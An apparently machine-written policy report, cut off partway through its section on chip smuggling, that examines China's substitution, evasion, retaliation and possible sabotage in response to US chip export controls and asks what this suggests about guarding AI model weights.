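# China's Responses to US Technology Denial and What They Suggest About Denying AI Model Weights

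## US technology controls and three possible Chinese responses

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. In 2026 it also restricted access to some leading AI models. These are cases of technology denial, which is any act that keeps a rival from getting a technology. A government can deny a technology through an export control, a rule that forbids sending an item, software or service abroad or requires a licence for it. A company can refuse to sell, and an owner can guard the technology well enough to prevent theft.

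That last form of denial matters more as AI models grow more capable. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. The leading US developers keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders use these "closed" models only through the developers' own services. If they made those weights very hard to steal, China might build equivalent models, retaliate economically against the United States and its companies, or attack the American projects. Nobody can yet observe which it would do, but the Chinese government and Chinese firms have been reacting for years to the denial of other technologies, above all chips.

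### Chips, memory and lithography machines

According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and contains billions of components that store, move and process data. An AI chip is suited to the arithmetic of AI models, which is largely multiplying big grids of numbers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) look for circuits dedicated to that multiplication, support for the number formats common in training, and very fast memory. Developers need such chips in large numbers. The largest system Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, the company xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 of them and about $7 billion worth of hardware. In their dataset, which covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing performance and China 15 per cent.

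Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Nvidia alone has roughly 70 per cent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Chip manufacturing, which is a separate business from design, is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the chips that the five biggest cloud companies design for themselves.

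An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking ordinary memory chips (DRAM). SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes HBM as a compromise between ordinary DRAM, which is cheap and dense but delivers data too slowly, and SRAM, which is extremely fast but stores little in a given space. *High Bandwidth Memory*, by Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), reports that only three companies produce HBM at a globally competitive scale, and that they do the difficult steps in a handful of facilities in East Asia. The leading memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, are now turning their production lines over to HBM, according to Jishnu and Ansari (2026) in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*.

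A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. Chipmakers use EUV for the most intricate layers of a chip and DUV for the rest, so even the best factories need both. Reuters' *Explainer-The $250 million ASML ‘printer’ behind Nvidia’s chips* (2026) reports that EUV machines cost about $250 million each and that would-be competitors in China and the United States are working on alternatives.

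Such costs and lead times keep the number of suppliers small, and nearly all of the suppliers sit in the United States or in countries friendly to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that this is what makes export controls on chips an option at all. The Netherlands, for example, blocks exports of EUV machines to China. In principle that should keep China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre "nodes", in the judgement of CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means a newer and denser one.)

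### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers these controls, issued the first package on 7 October 2022. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the rules. Exporters needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply factories in China that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. By default, the Bureau would refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories develop or produce chips, and the rules extended to some products that foreign companies make outside the United States.

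The Bureau justified the controls by arguing that China used these capabilities to produce advanced weapons, speed up military planning and decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Critics have disputed the thresholds it set. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, points out that nobody in the industry regarded 16 or 14 nanometres as cutting-edge in 2022, when the leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5.

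Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These were versions of its restricted chips with the chip-to-chip connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. That was enough to keep the chips outside the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

The second package, in October 2023, closed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes how officials dropped connection speed as a test, kept the old performance threshold and added a limit on "performance density", which is computing power relative to chip area. They also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so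 that Chinese companies could no longer buy them through foreign subsidiaries. The package covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment as well. Officials again justified the controls by pointing to China's military modernisation, but gave AI more prominence, citing electronic warfare, signals intelligence and facial-recognition surveillance. Nvidia responded with another reduced chip, the H20, which Washington later restricted and then licensed.

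In December 2024 the Bureau turned to what China would need to make AI chips itself, placing controls on HBM, 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software for developing or producing chips. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exporters may send controlled goods only with a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives the objectives as slowing China's development of AI with military potential and impairing its development of an "indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second objective shows that preventing substitution had become a declared purpose of the controls.

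The US government has kept changing the rules since then. A January 2025 regulation would have restricted China's access to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it within months.

### Four responses and the evidence for each

People fear that China might respond to better-guarded model weights with substitution, retaliation or sabotage. Evasion should be considered too, because a country that can still obtain a technology has less need to replace it and less reason to punish anyone for withholding it.

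| Response | Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replacing a denied foreign technology with one developed or made at home | Domestic output of the denied item grows faster than it did before the denial, and faster than output of similar items still on sale from abroad | Growth only continues its earlier trend, or buyers return to the foreign product as soon as they can |
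| Evasion | Getting the denied technology anyway, by smuggling, by renting it abroad or by copying it | Seizures, convictions, or denied chips at work in China without a licence | Lasting shortages, with Chinese firms making do with weaker equipment |
| Retaliation | An overt measure meant to impose a cost on the denying country or its companies | Officials name the US measure as their reason, or offer to lift the penalty in exchange for relief | Beijing had the measure in preparation beforehand, or keeps it after the US measure ends |
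| Sabotage | Deliberate damage to or disruption of a rival's facilities, systems or projects, as distinct from spying on them | Damage that investigators trace to the Chinese state and can connect with the denial | Years of denial in which China had both motive and access, and investigators found no such damage |

Some conduct is hard to classify. Buying an A800 in 2022 was not evasion, because Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US export controls and sold it openly. Stealing a model's weights would be evasion by copying, even if the victim considered it hostile. The hardest cases fall between spying and sabotage, because an intruder can use the same access to read files or to wreck machines. Security agencies use the term "pre-positioning" for gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure to be able to disrupt it later. Pre-positioning is evidence that a state wants the option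 of sabotage, which is weaker than evidence that it has carried it out.

### Sequence and cause

A Chinese action that follows a US control is not necessarily a result of it. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the record, especially for substitution, because China set out to make its own chips long before October 2022. In 2014 the government adopted a national chip policy that, according to the Congressional Research Service, aimed for a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. It set up a national investment fund for chips the same year. Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy Beijing published in 2015, included chips among its priorities. China pursued self-sufficiency in this period largely with American equipment. US exports of chipmaking machinery to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021.

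American denial also began before 2022. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from US suppliers for breaking the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE's main operations stopped within weeks, and Washington lifted the ban that July in return for a large fine and management changes. In 2019 the Bureau added Huawei, a much bigger company, to the Entity List, and a year later it extended its controls to foreign factories that used US technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei. These two cases gave Chinese planners reason to distrust American supply well before the first of the three packages. A comparison that starts in October 2022 will therefore count some of China's reaction to US denial as what China would have done anyway. The policy of 2014 is a better baseline because it came before both cases.

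China's policy also helped cause the US controls. CSET attributes the tightening of US chip controls partly to China's efforts to build its own industry under Made in China 2025, and the objectives of the December 2024 package suggest the same. If Washington controls whatever China is already trying hardest to make, controls and Chinese progress will appear together even where the controls did not contribute to that progress.

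Timing can mislead in other ways. Drafting a control takes months, and news of it leaks. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese firms may then stockpile chips and machinery before the rule takes effect, so the response can come before the control that prompted it. US measures also overlap. China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements on 4 April 2025, and Triolo treats this as a reaction to the accumulated chip controls. But President Trump had announced sweeping new tariffs two days earlier, and the date alone cannot show how much each contributed.

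Specialists disagree about what the controls changed. Triolo says they have "demonstrably accelerated" China's development of domestic alternatives and forced Beijing to get serious about its own mineral export controls, which he says had been in the making since 2022. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang 2025), which draws on Chinese-language sources, reports that Chinese analysts expect their country to keep pursuing technological independence even if Washington relaxed the controls. One analyst describes the effect of the restrictions as "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration". Such statements deserve some skepticism, because it suits Beijing for Americans to believe that controls are futile, and Duchâtel notes that doubts are meant to stay hidden from foreigners.

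Triolo's claim is mainly about speed and the Chinese analysts' claim is about direction, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The evidence on direction is fairly good. China pursued dominance in electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels with the same tools of state money and fierce domestic competition, and it did so without any American embargo comparable to the one on chips. Speed is harder to judge. Duchâtel and colleagues note that chips are the only one of the ten priority areas of Made in China 2025 in which the government missed its targets. Some analysts take this as proof that the restrictions work, but it could equally reflect how hard chips are to make. Either way, it fits poorly with the idea that denial, on balance, has helped China's chip industry so far. For the question about model weights, only the part of China's response that denial would cause matters.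 If China would have built its own models anyway, its doing so does not count against protecting American ones.

### State and firms, public and covert

China is also not a single actor. Chang, one of the contributors to *Semiconductors*, describes a "market-driven but state-commanded" industry in which the central government sets goals, local governments back rival companies with investment funds, and the companies compete hard with one another. A chipmaker that switches to Chinese equipment may be obeying an instruction, responding to a subsidy, or protecting itself against the next US rule. Only the first two reflect Chinese government policy. A trader who smuggles chips may have no connection with the government.

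Sometimes the two are hard to separate. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the government and reportedly transferred research teams and design capabilities with it. The Bureau never put Honor on the Entity List, so it could resume partnerships with US suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Huawei had a clear commercial motive for the sale, and state-backed buyers made it possible.

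The responses also differ in how visible they are. Retaliation is normally public, since a penalty puts pressure on Washington only if Washington notices it. Some of it is still hidden, because when Chinese antitrust officials approve mergers between foreign chip companies, they publish some of their conditions and keep others confidential. Evasion and spying come to light mainly through investigations and court cases, so the known cases are a minimum. Sabotage is the hardest to observe, because the attacker wants to hide it, the damage may look like an accident, and the victim may prefer to say nothing. A ban on mineral exports would almost certainly be reported, but sabotage may have occurred without anyone recognising or disclosing it.

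## Chinese chipmaking after October 2022

When the first US package of chip export controls took effect, China already had a national chip policy and a large chip industry, most of which ran on foreign machines. The government responded with more money and with orders to buy Chinese products. Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them, found ways to work without some of the equipment and memory that the US had cut off. They now make hundreds of thousands of AI chips. But Huawei's output in 2026 provides less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and about a third of the chips still depend on foreign memory.

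### Money and guaranteed customers

The national chip fund pools capital from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies and uses it to buy stakes in chip firms. Its third phase began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), up from 204 billion yuan for the second phase in 2019. The controls may have made the third phase larger, but they may not have caused it, since the fund had started a new phase every five years since 2014. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that public funding for China's whole chip effort has reached about $150 billion, nearly three times the $52.7 billion in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

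Chinese toolmakers had long lacked customers more than money. Chip factories preferred foreign tools because they worked better, and before the controls tightened, domestic toolmakers held only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market. CSIS argues that the controls changed this by making foreign supply unreliable. A factory that may lose its American supplier next year has a reason to try a Chinese machine now, and the toolmaker can then improve it by working with a paying customer.

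In addition to this commercial motive, Chinese buyers faced government orders to use domestic suppliers. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Duchâtel and colleagues describe a Shanghai rule requiring 50 per cent domestic sourcing, which Beijing later extended nationwide. In November 2025 Beijing began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and sites less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones. Chip factories must buy half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*, which estimates that this threatens $18 billion a year in American sales.

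CSIS's explanation depends on Chinese customers losing access to a product they had been buying, or fearing that they will. This limits how well it applies to AI model weights. Developers of closed models have never sold their weights, so guarding them better would not remove a product from the Chinese market or send new customers to Chinese developers.

Huawei coordinates much of the chip effort. Duchâtel and colleagues describe Chinese policy as an attempt to run many separate firms as if they were one integrated manufacturer, a company that designs, makes and packages its own chips. Huawei organises the suppliers, supports their research and defines technical standards. A drive to fit future Chinese AI models to Chinese hardware also gives its chips a market. Huawei has strong commercial reasons to do all this, so its conduct is poor evidence of what the state would have had to force firms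 to do.

### Printing fine patterns with older machines

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has been on the Entity List since December 2020. It has no EUV machines, but it makes 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by using DUV machines to expose the same layer of a wafer several times, a technique called multipatterning.

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

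k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and in practice cannot go much below 0.28. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 40 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with light of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, gets down to about 13.

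Lines 40 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width repeat every 80 nanometres. The finest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has to repeat about every 40 nanometres, so the factory splits the dense pattern into two sparse ones. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, exposes every second line, develops the image and etches it in. It then repeats these steps for the lines in between. Alternatively, the factory deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and etches the original line away, which leaves two lines for every one it printed. Doing this twice leaves four.

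Each additional pass takes up time on machines for lithography, etching and deposition, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. The passes must also line up to within a few nanometres, and each can introduce defects. If multipatterning adds 30 steps and each step ruins 0.5 per cent of the chips, the factory loses 14 per cent of its chips to those steps.

Defects reduce yield most for large dies. A die is a single piece of silicon, and an AI chip may combine several. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, the yield (the share of dies that work) is about e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI notes that Huawei went from two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, and thinks yield was the likely reason. With an illustrative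 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives a yield of 26 per cent for the larger die and 45 per cent for the smaller. SMIC does not publish its real yields. The smaller dies leave each chip with 40 per cent less silicon to compute with.

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser, and the company to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade. SMIC is trying to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and has started pilot runs at 5 nanometres, where yield remains the main obstacle, according to The Next Web.

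SMIC has only partly replaced foreign technology, because its DUV machines come from abroad. ASML shipped what it legally could before the Netherlands tightened its rules in January 2024, and China's share of ASML's revenue had reached 49 per cent by the first half of that year, according to the blog Live in the Future. Chinese factories also rely on the manufacturer to service these machines. The MATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop sales of the better DUV machines to China and servicing of those already there. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of SMIC's existing factories.

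### Huawei's chips and their memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. These counts understate Nvidia's lead because Huawei's chips are much less powerful. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and less than a sixth that of Nvidia's current B300. Measured by the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its total is 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

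Huawei's chips look more competitive per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950 with HBM costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar and roughly the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips for the end of 2026. In systems that large, distant chips have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps traffic between nearby chips.

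For now, the supply of memory limits Huawei more than the supply of processors from SMIC does. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how much of the growth depends on Chinese supply.

| Chips in 2026 | Model | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, which Chinese firms can make |
| 430,000 | Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles, or smuggled in 2025 |
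| 240,000 | Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
| 80,000 | Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Half of the output therefore consists of the 950PR, a chip that Huawei appears to have designed to cope with the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It probably uses a type of memory common in phones, and it moves data at half the speed of the previous year's 910C. The lower speed matters less when a model is reading a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than when it is writing an answer, which requires reading its weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei markets the 950PR for reading prompts and saves its HBM for chips that write answers.

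The 910C relies more on foreign parts. A teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Much of what looked like rapid substitution in 2024 and 2025 was Huawei using up foreign parts.

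CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to fill the gap. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis projections in which CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But in spring 2026 The Next Web reported that CXMT's schedule for HBM3, a generation that foreign makers have moved beyond, had slipped and that mass production within the year looked unlikely. If so, the table's figure of 240,000 chips is too high.

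Even on the faster schedule, Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. The memory shortage will ease by then, but Nvidia's chips will be even further ahead of Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case where Chinese HBM capacity is about 18 times what it was at the end of 2026. That is still less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

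CSIS counts at least nine Chinese designers that have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 units of a chip that it compares to Nvidia's H20. Designers other than Huawei add to China's total, but they also compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

### Chipmaking tools and the search for EUV

Chinese toolmakers have advanced faster than Chinese chip designers. CSIS reports that their share of the home market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the 30 per cent target in Made in China 2025. They supply about 40 per cent of that market's tools for etching and thin-film deposition. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were often still growing with the industry, but much more slowly than they would have if Chinese factories had not been designing American equipment out of their production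 lines.

CSIS thinks the gains probably come from equipment for older types of chips. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. The 2022 US controls did not target 28-nanometre production, which means Chinese firms are replacing foreign tools fastest where they could mostly still buy them. They may be preparing for future controls or complying with the 50 per cent rule, or this may be the ordinary progress of a subsidised industry that began with the easier machines.

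Lithography is the hardest part. Scientists at a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine. CSIS describes the builders as former ASML engineers who used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand, so the project mixes substitution and copying. A laboratory machine that produces the right light still needs much more development before it can print thousands of wafers a week without breaking down. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

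Huawei is developing a technique called "LogicFolding", which stacks layers of transistors so that a chip made with older machines can hold as many per square millimetre as a more advanced one. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own processors in 2028, starting from a much denser process.

### Chinese chips in use

The effect of the shortage is visible at Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated in November 2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity. It estimates that in August 2026 the site had Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, drew 170 megawatts and had cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI put the site's computing capacity at about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data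 centre in the world.

China's gap looks smaller when measured in time. Horinger has reached the 80,000 H100-equivalents that the largest site in Epoch AI's records had in August 2024, which puts it two years behind the world record. But the record has doubled every seven months since then, and Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow only to 141,000 by early 2028. One site does not show a country's total computing power, and Chinese companies may spread their chips over more, smaller sites. But the production figures show the same disparity, so the way the chips are spread cannot explain much of it.

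Chinese developers have had more success running models on Ascend chips than training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, according to Epoch AI. It then went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, however, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving users is easier because a fault on one chip interrupts only some answers, while training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Serving also accounts for a large and growing share of demand for computing power, and using Ascend chips for it frees Nvidia chips for training.

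Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this and other such claims are plausible. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's but thinks the controls could help it improve, because developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find faults that Huawei can then fix. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

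### Studies of the firms that US controls hit

These figures do not show what would have happened without the controls. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing Chinese firms affected by a control with similar firms that were not. They measure how much each group changed after the control and attribute the additional change in the affected firms to it. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if both groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. The October 2022 package is hard to study this way because it hit nearly the whole advanced chip industry at once. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the Entity List, which the US Commerce Department has applied to different firms at different times, and from an older rule.

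That older rule, from 2007, restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The department had proposed controlling 77 categories of goods but dropped 18, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used as a comparison group in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods bought 89.5 per cent less of them from the United States, relative to the earlier average. Their imports of these goods from the whole world also fell, by 55.4 per cent, so they did not simply switch to other foreign suppliers. They spent 49.1 per cent more on research and development than the comparison firms and applied for 41.3 per cent more patents. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose even more, by 361 per cent.

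This is the best evidence that denial can cause innovation in China, but it has some weaknesses as a guide to the present. Officials chose which goods to drop partly by military importance and by whether other countries sold them, so the two groups differed from the start. The response came mainly from firms the state did not own, at a time when Beijing's chip policy was far less ambitious. Patents and research budgets also measure effort, and a firm that has to redesign a product around a missing part will spend more on research even if the new product is worse.

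*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, combines data on business relationships with the dates on which 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes joined US control lists. After a listing, the Chinese firms ended relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They had shown no such shift before being listed. Suppliers from third countries that already served these firms also earned more, which means they replaced some of the American sales. These suppliers included ASML until the Dutch government stepped in.

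The affected US suppliers adjusted less well. In the three years after a listing, they found no new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for the Chinese ones. Their revenues fell by 8.6 per cent, and their shares lost 2.5 per cent on average, or $130 billion in total. The data on relationships count suppliers but do not measure the quality of their products, so they cannot show whether the Chinese replacements were as good.

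Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared Chinese firms listed under US export controls with unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. They found that listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent. Listing did not significantly affect solvency, so the typical firm shrank but survived. These losses may be overstated, because the data cannot show whether a listed company moved business to a new, unlisted one. Huawei's sale of Honor shows how large such a transfer can be. The results do not contradict the findings on innovation, because a firm can increase its research while losing half its sales.

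Patents also show a loss of contact with American research. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the fields that the United States restricted, relative to other fields, while applications from China itself showed no significant decline. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that sanctions in a field reduced the patents of Chinese firms with American collaborators, though firms that already held many patents suffered less. Denial therefore seems to push suppliers of the missing goods to innovate and to set back firms that had relied on working with Americans.

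Software developers may have reacted too. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied public code projects for language models to work on them. Around the dates of major US measures, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power. The timing fits a reaction to the controls, but Chinese companies were releasing many open-weight models in the same years, and that alone would have attracted Chinese developers.

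*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024), which often comes up in this debate, models how US income changes when Washington makes a foreign industry less productive. It does not study Chinese firms. The paper uses "sabotage" to mean any such policy, including export controls. In the model, buyers get each good from the cheapest source. If a control raises foreign costs only a little, foreigners still make the good and Americans pay more for it. If it raises them enough, production moves to the United States, American wages rise relative to foreign ones, and imports of everything else become cheaper for Americans. With figures for the chip industry, where the United States imports 57 per cent of its chips, partial denial lowers American income and comprehensive denial raises it.

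The model assumes that the other country does not retaliate and that nobody learns from experience, so it cannot show whether denial leads to innovation or to counter-measures. It also treats all foreign chip producers as one country, while the actual controls target China. It does suggest that half-measures can harm the country that imposes them.

### Faster self-reliance and a lasting shortage

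CSIS concludes that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up Chinese self-reliance, and that any American advantage may be short-lived. Its best evidence is the rise of domestic toolmakers. Two other figures are weaker evidence. CSIS notes that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 after the controls, but the controls came in October and cannot explain much of a full-year fall. It also cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chip market in 2026, but their share is rising partly because foreign firms are allowed to sell less, as well as because Chinese firms are selling more.

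The sources also disagree on how self-reliant China has become. CSIS says domestic production covered about 30 per cent of Chinese chip consumption in 2025, far below the official target of 70 per cent. The Next Web gives a self-sufficiency rate of 33 per cent for 2024 and about 50 per cent for 2025. Factories take years to build, so a jump of that size in one year is hard to believe, and the two figures may well measure different things.

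The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls still constrain China and that its chip shortage will worsen as demand grows. It claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. Epoch AI's figures do not support this, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to everything Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The claim could hold only if the increase started from a much lower base, such as the number of chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM alone.

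The Council's argument about imports is stronger. It calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington agreed in January 2026 to consider licensing, would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that such changes to the rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If a change in American licensing can add more to China's supply than years of domestic effort, the controls are still holding that supply down. (Beijing has discouraged companies from buying these chips, which suggests that it cares about more than the quantity of computing power.)

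Both views can be right, because CSIS is describing the Chinese chip industry, which has gained customers and money since 2022, while the Council is describing the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, which is lower than it would be if they could buy chips freely. The evidence for the Council's view is stronger. Nobody disputes that Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips without the controls, but the Chinese chip industry's growth began long before 2022 and has several possible causes. The disagreement is about whether the industry's additional growth will eventually outweigh the lost years of supply.

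Better data on tools would help settle how much of the growth the controls caused. Each US package restricted different types of tools. If the controls were the cause, the Chinese share of each type should have risen faster after that type was restricted, or after news of the restriction leaked, than the Chinese share of types still on sale. If the shares rose together regardless of the dates, the 50 per cent rule and the older industrial policy would be better explanations. Data on SMIC's yields would show whether multipatterning is becoming an economical way to make AI chips or is still something only customers without alternatives would pay for.

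Memory will be the earliest test of CSIS's view. Once the stockpile of foreign memory runs out, Huawei's output in 2027 will depend on how much memory CXMT can make, how much Huawei can smuggle, and how many customers accept chips without HBM. If output keeps growing on Chinese HBM, that view will look much stronger. If it stalls, the growth in 2025 and 2026 will have depended more on Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC than on Chinese substitution.

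## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies that did not want to wait for Huawei could use Nvidia's best chips by buying smuggled ones or renting time on chips in data centres outside China. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026. Smuggled chips may have provided about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. By another estimate, rented foreign chips provided about a fifth of the AI computing power available to Chinese users in 2026.

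### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling started small. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). Allen, a CSIS researcher who testified to a House committee in 2025, knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but had heard from industry sources that large operations were running by early 2024. This timing makes sense because Chinese buyers could legally buy the A800 and H800 for a year after the first US package, until the October 2023 rules ended those sales.

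Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its estimates of how many chips were smuggled with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk. The table gives each middle estimate and its 90 per cent range.

| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

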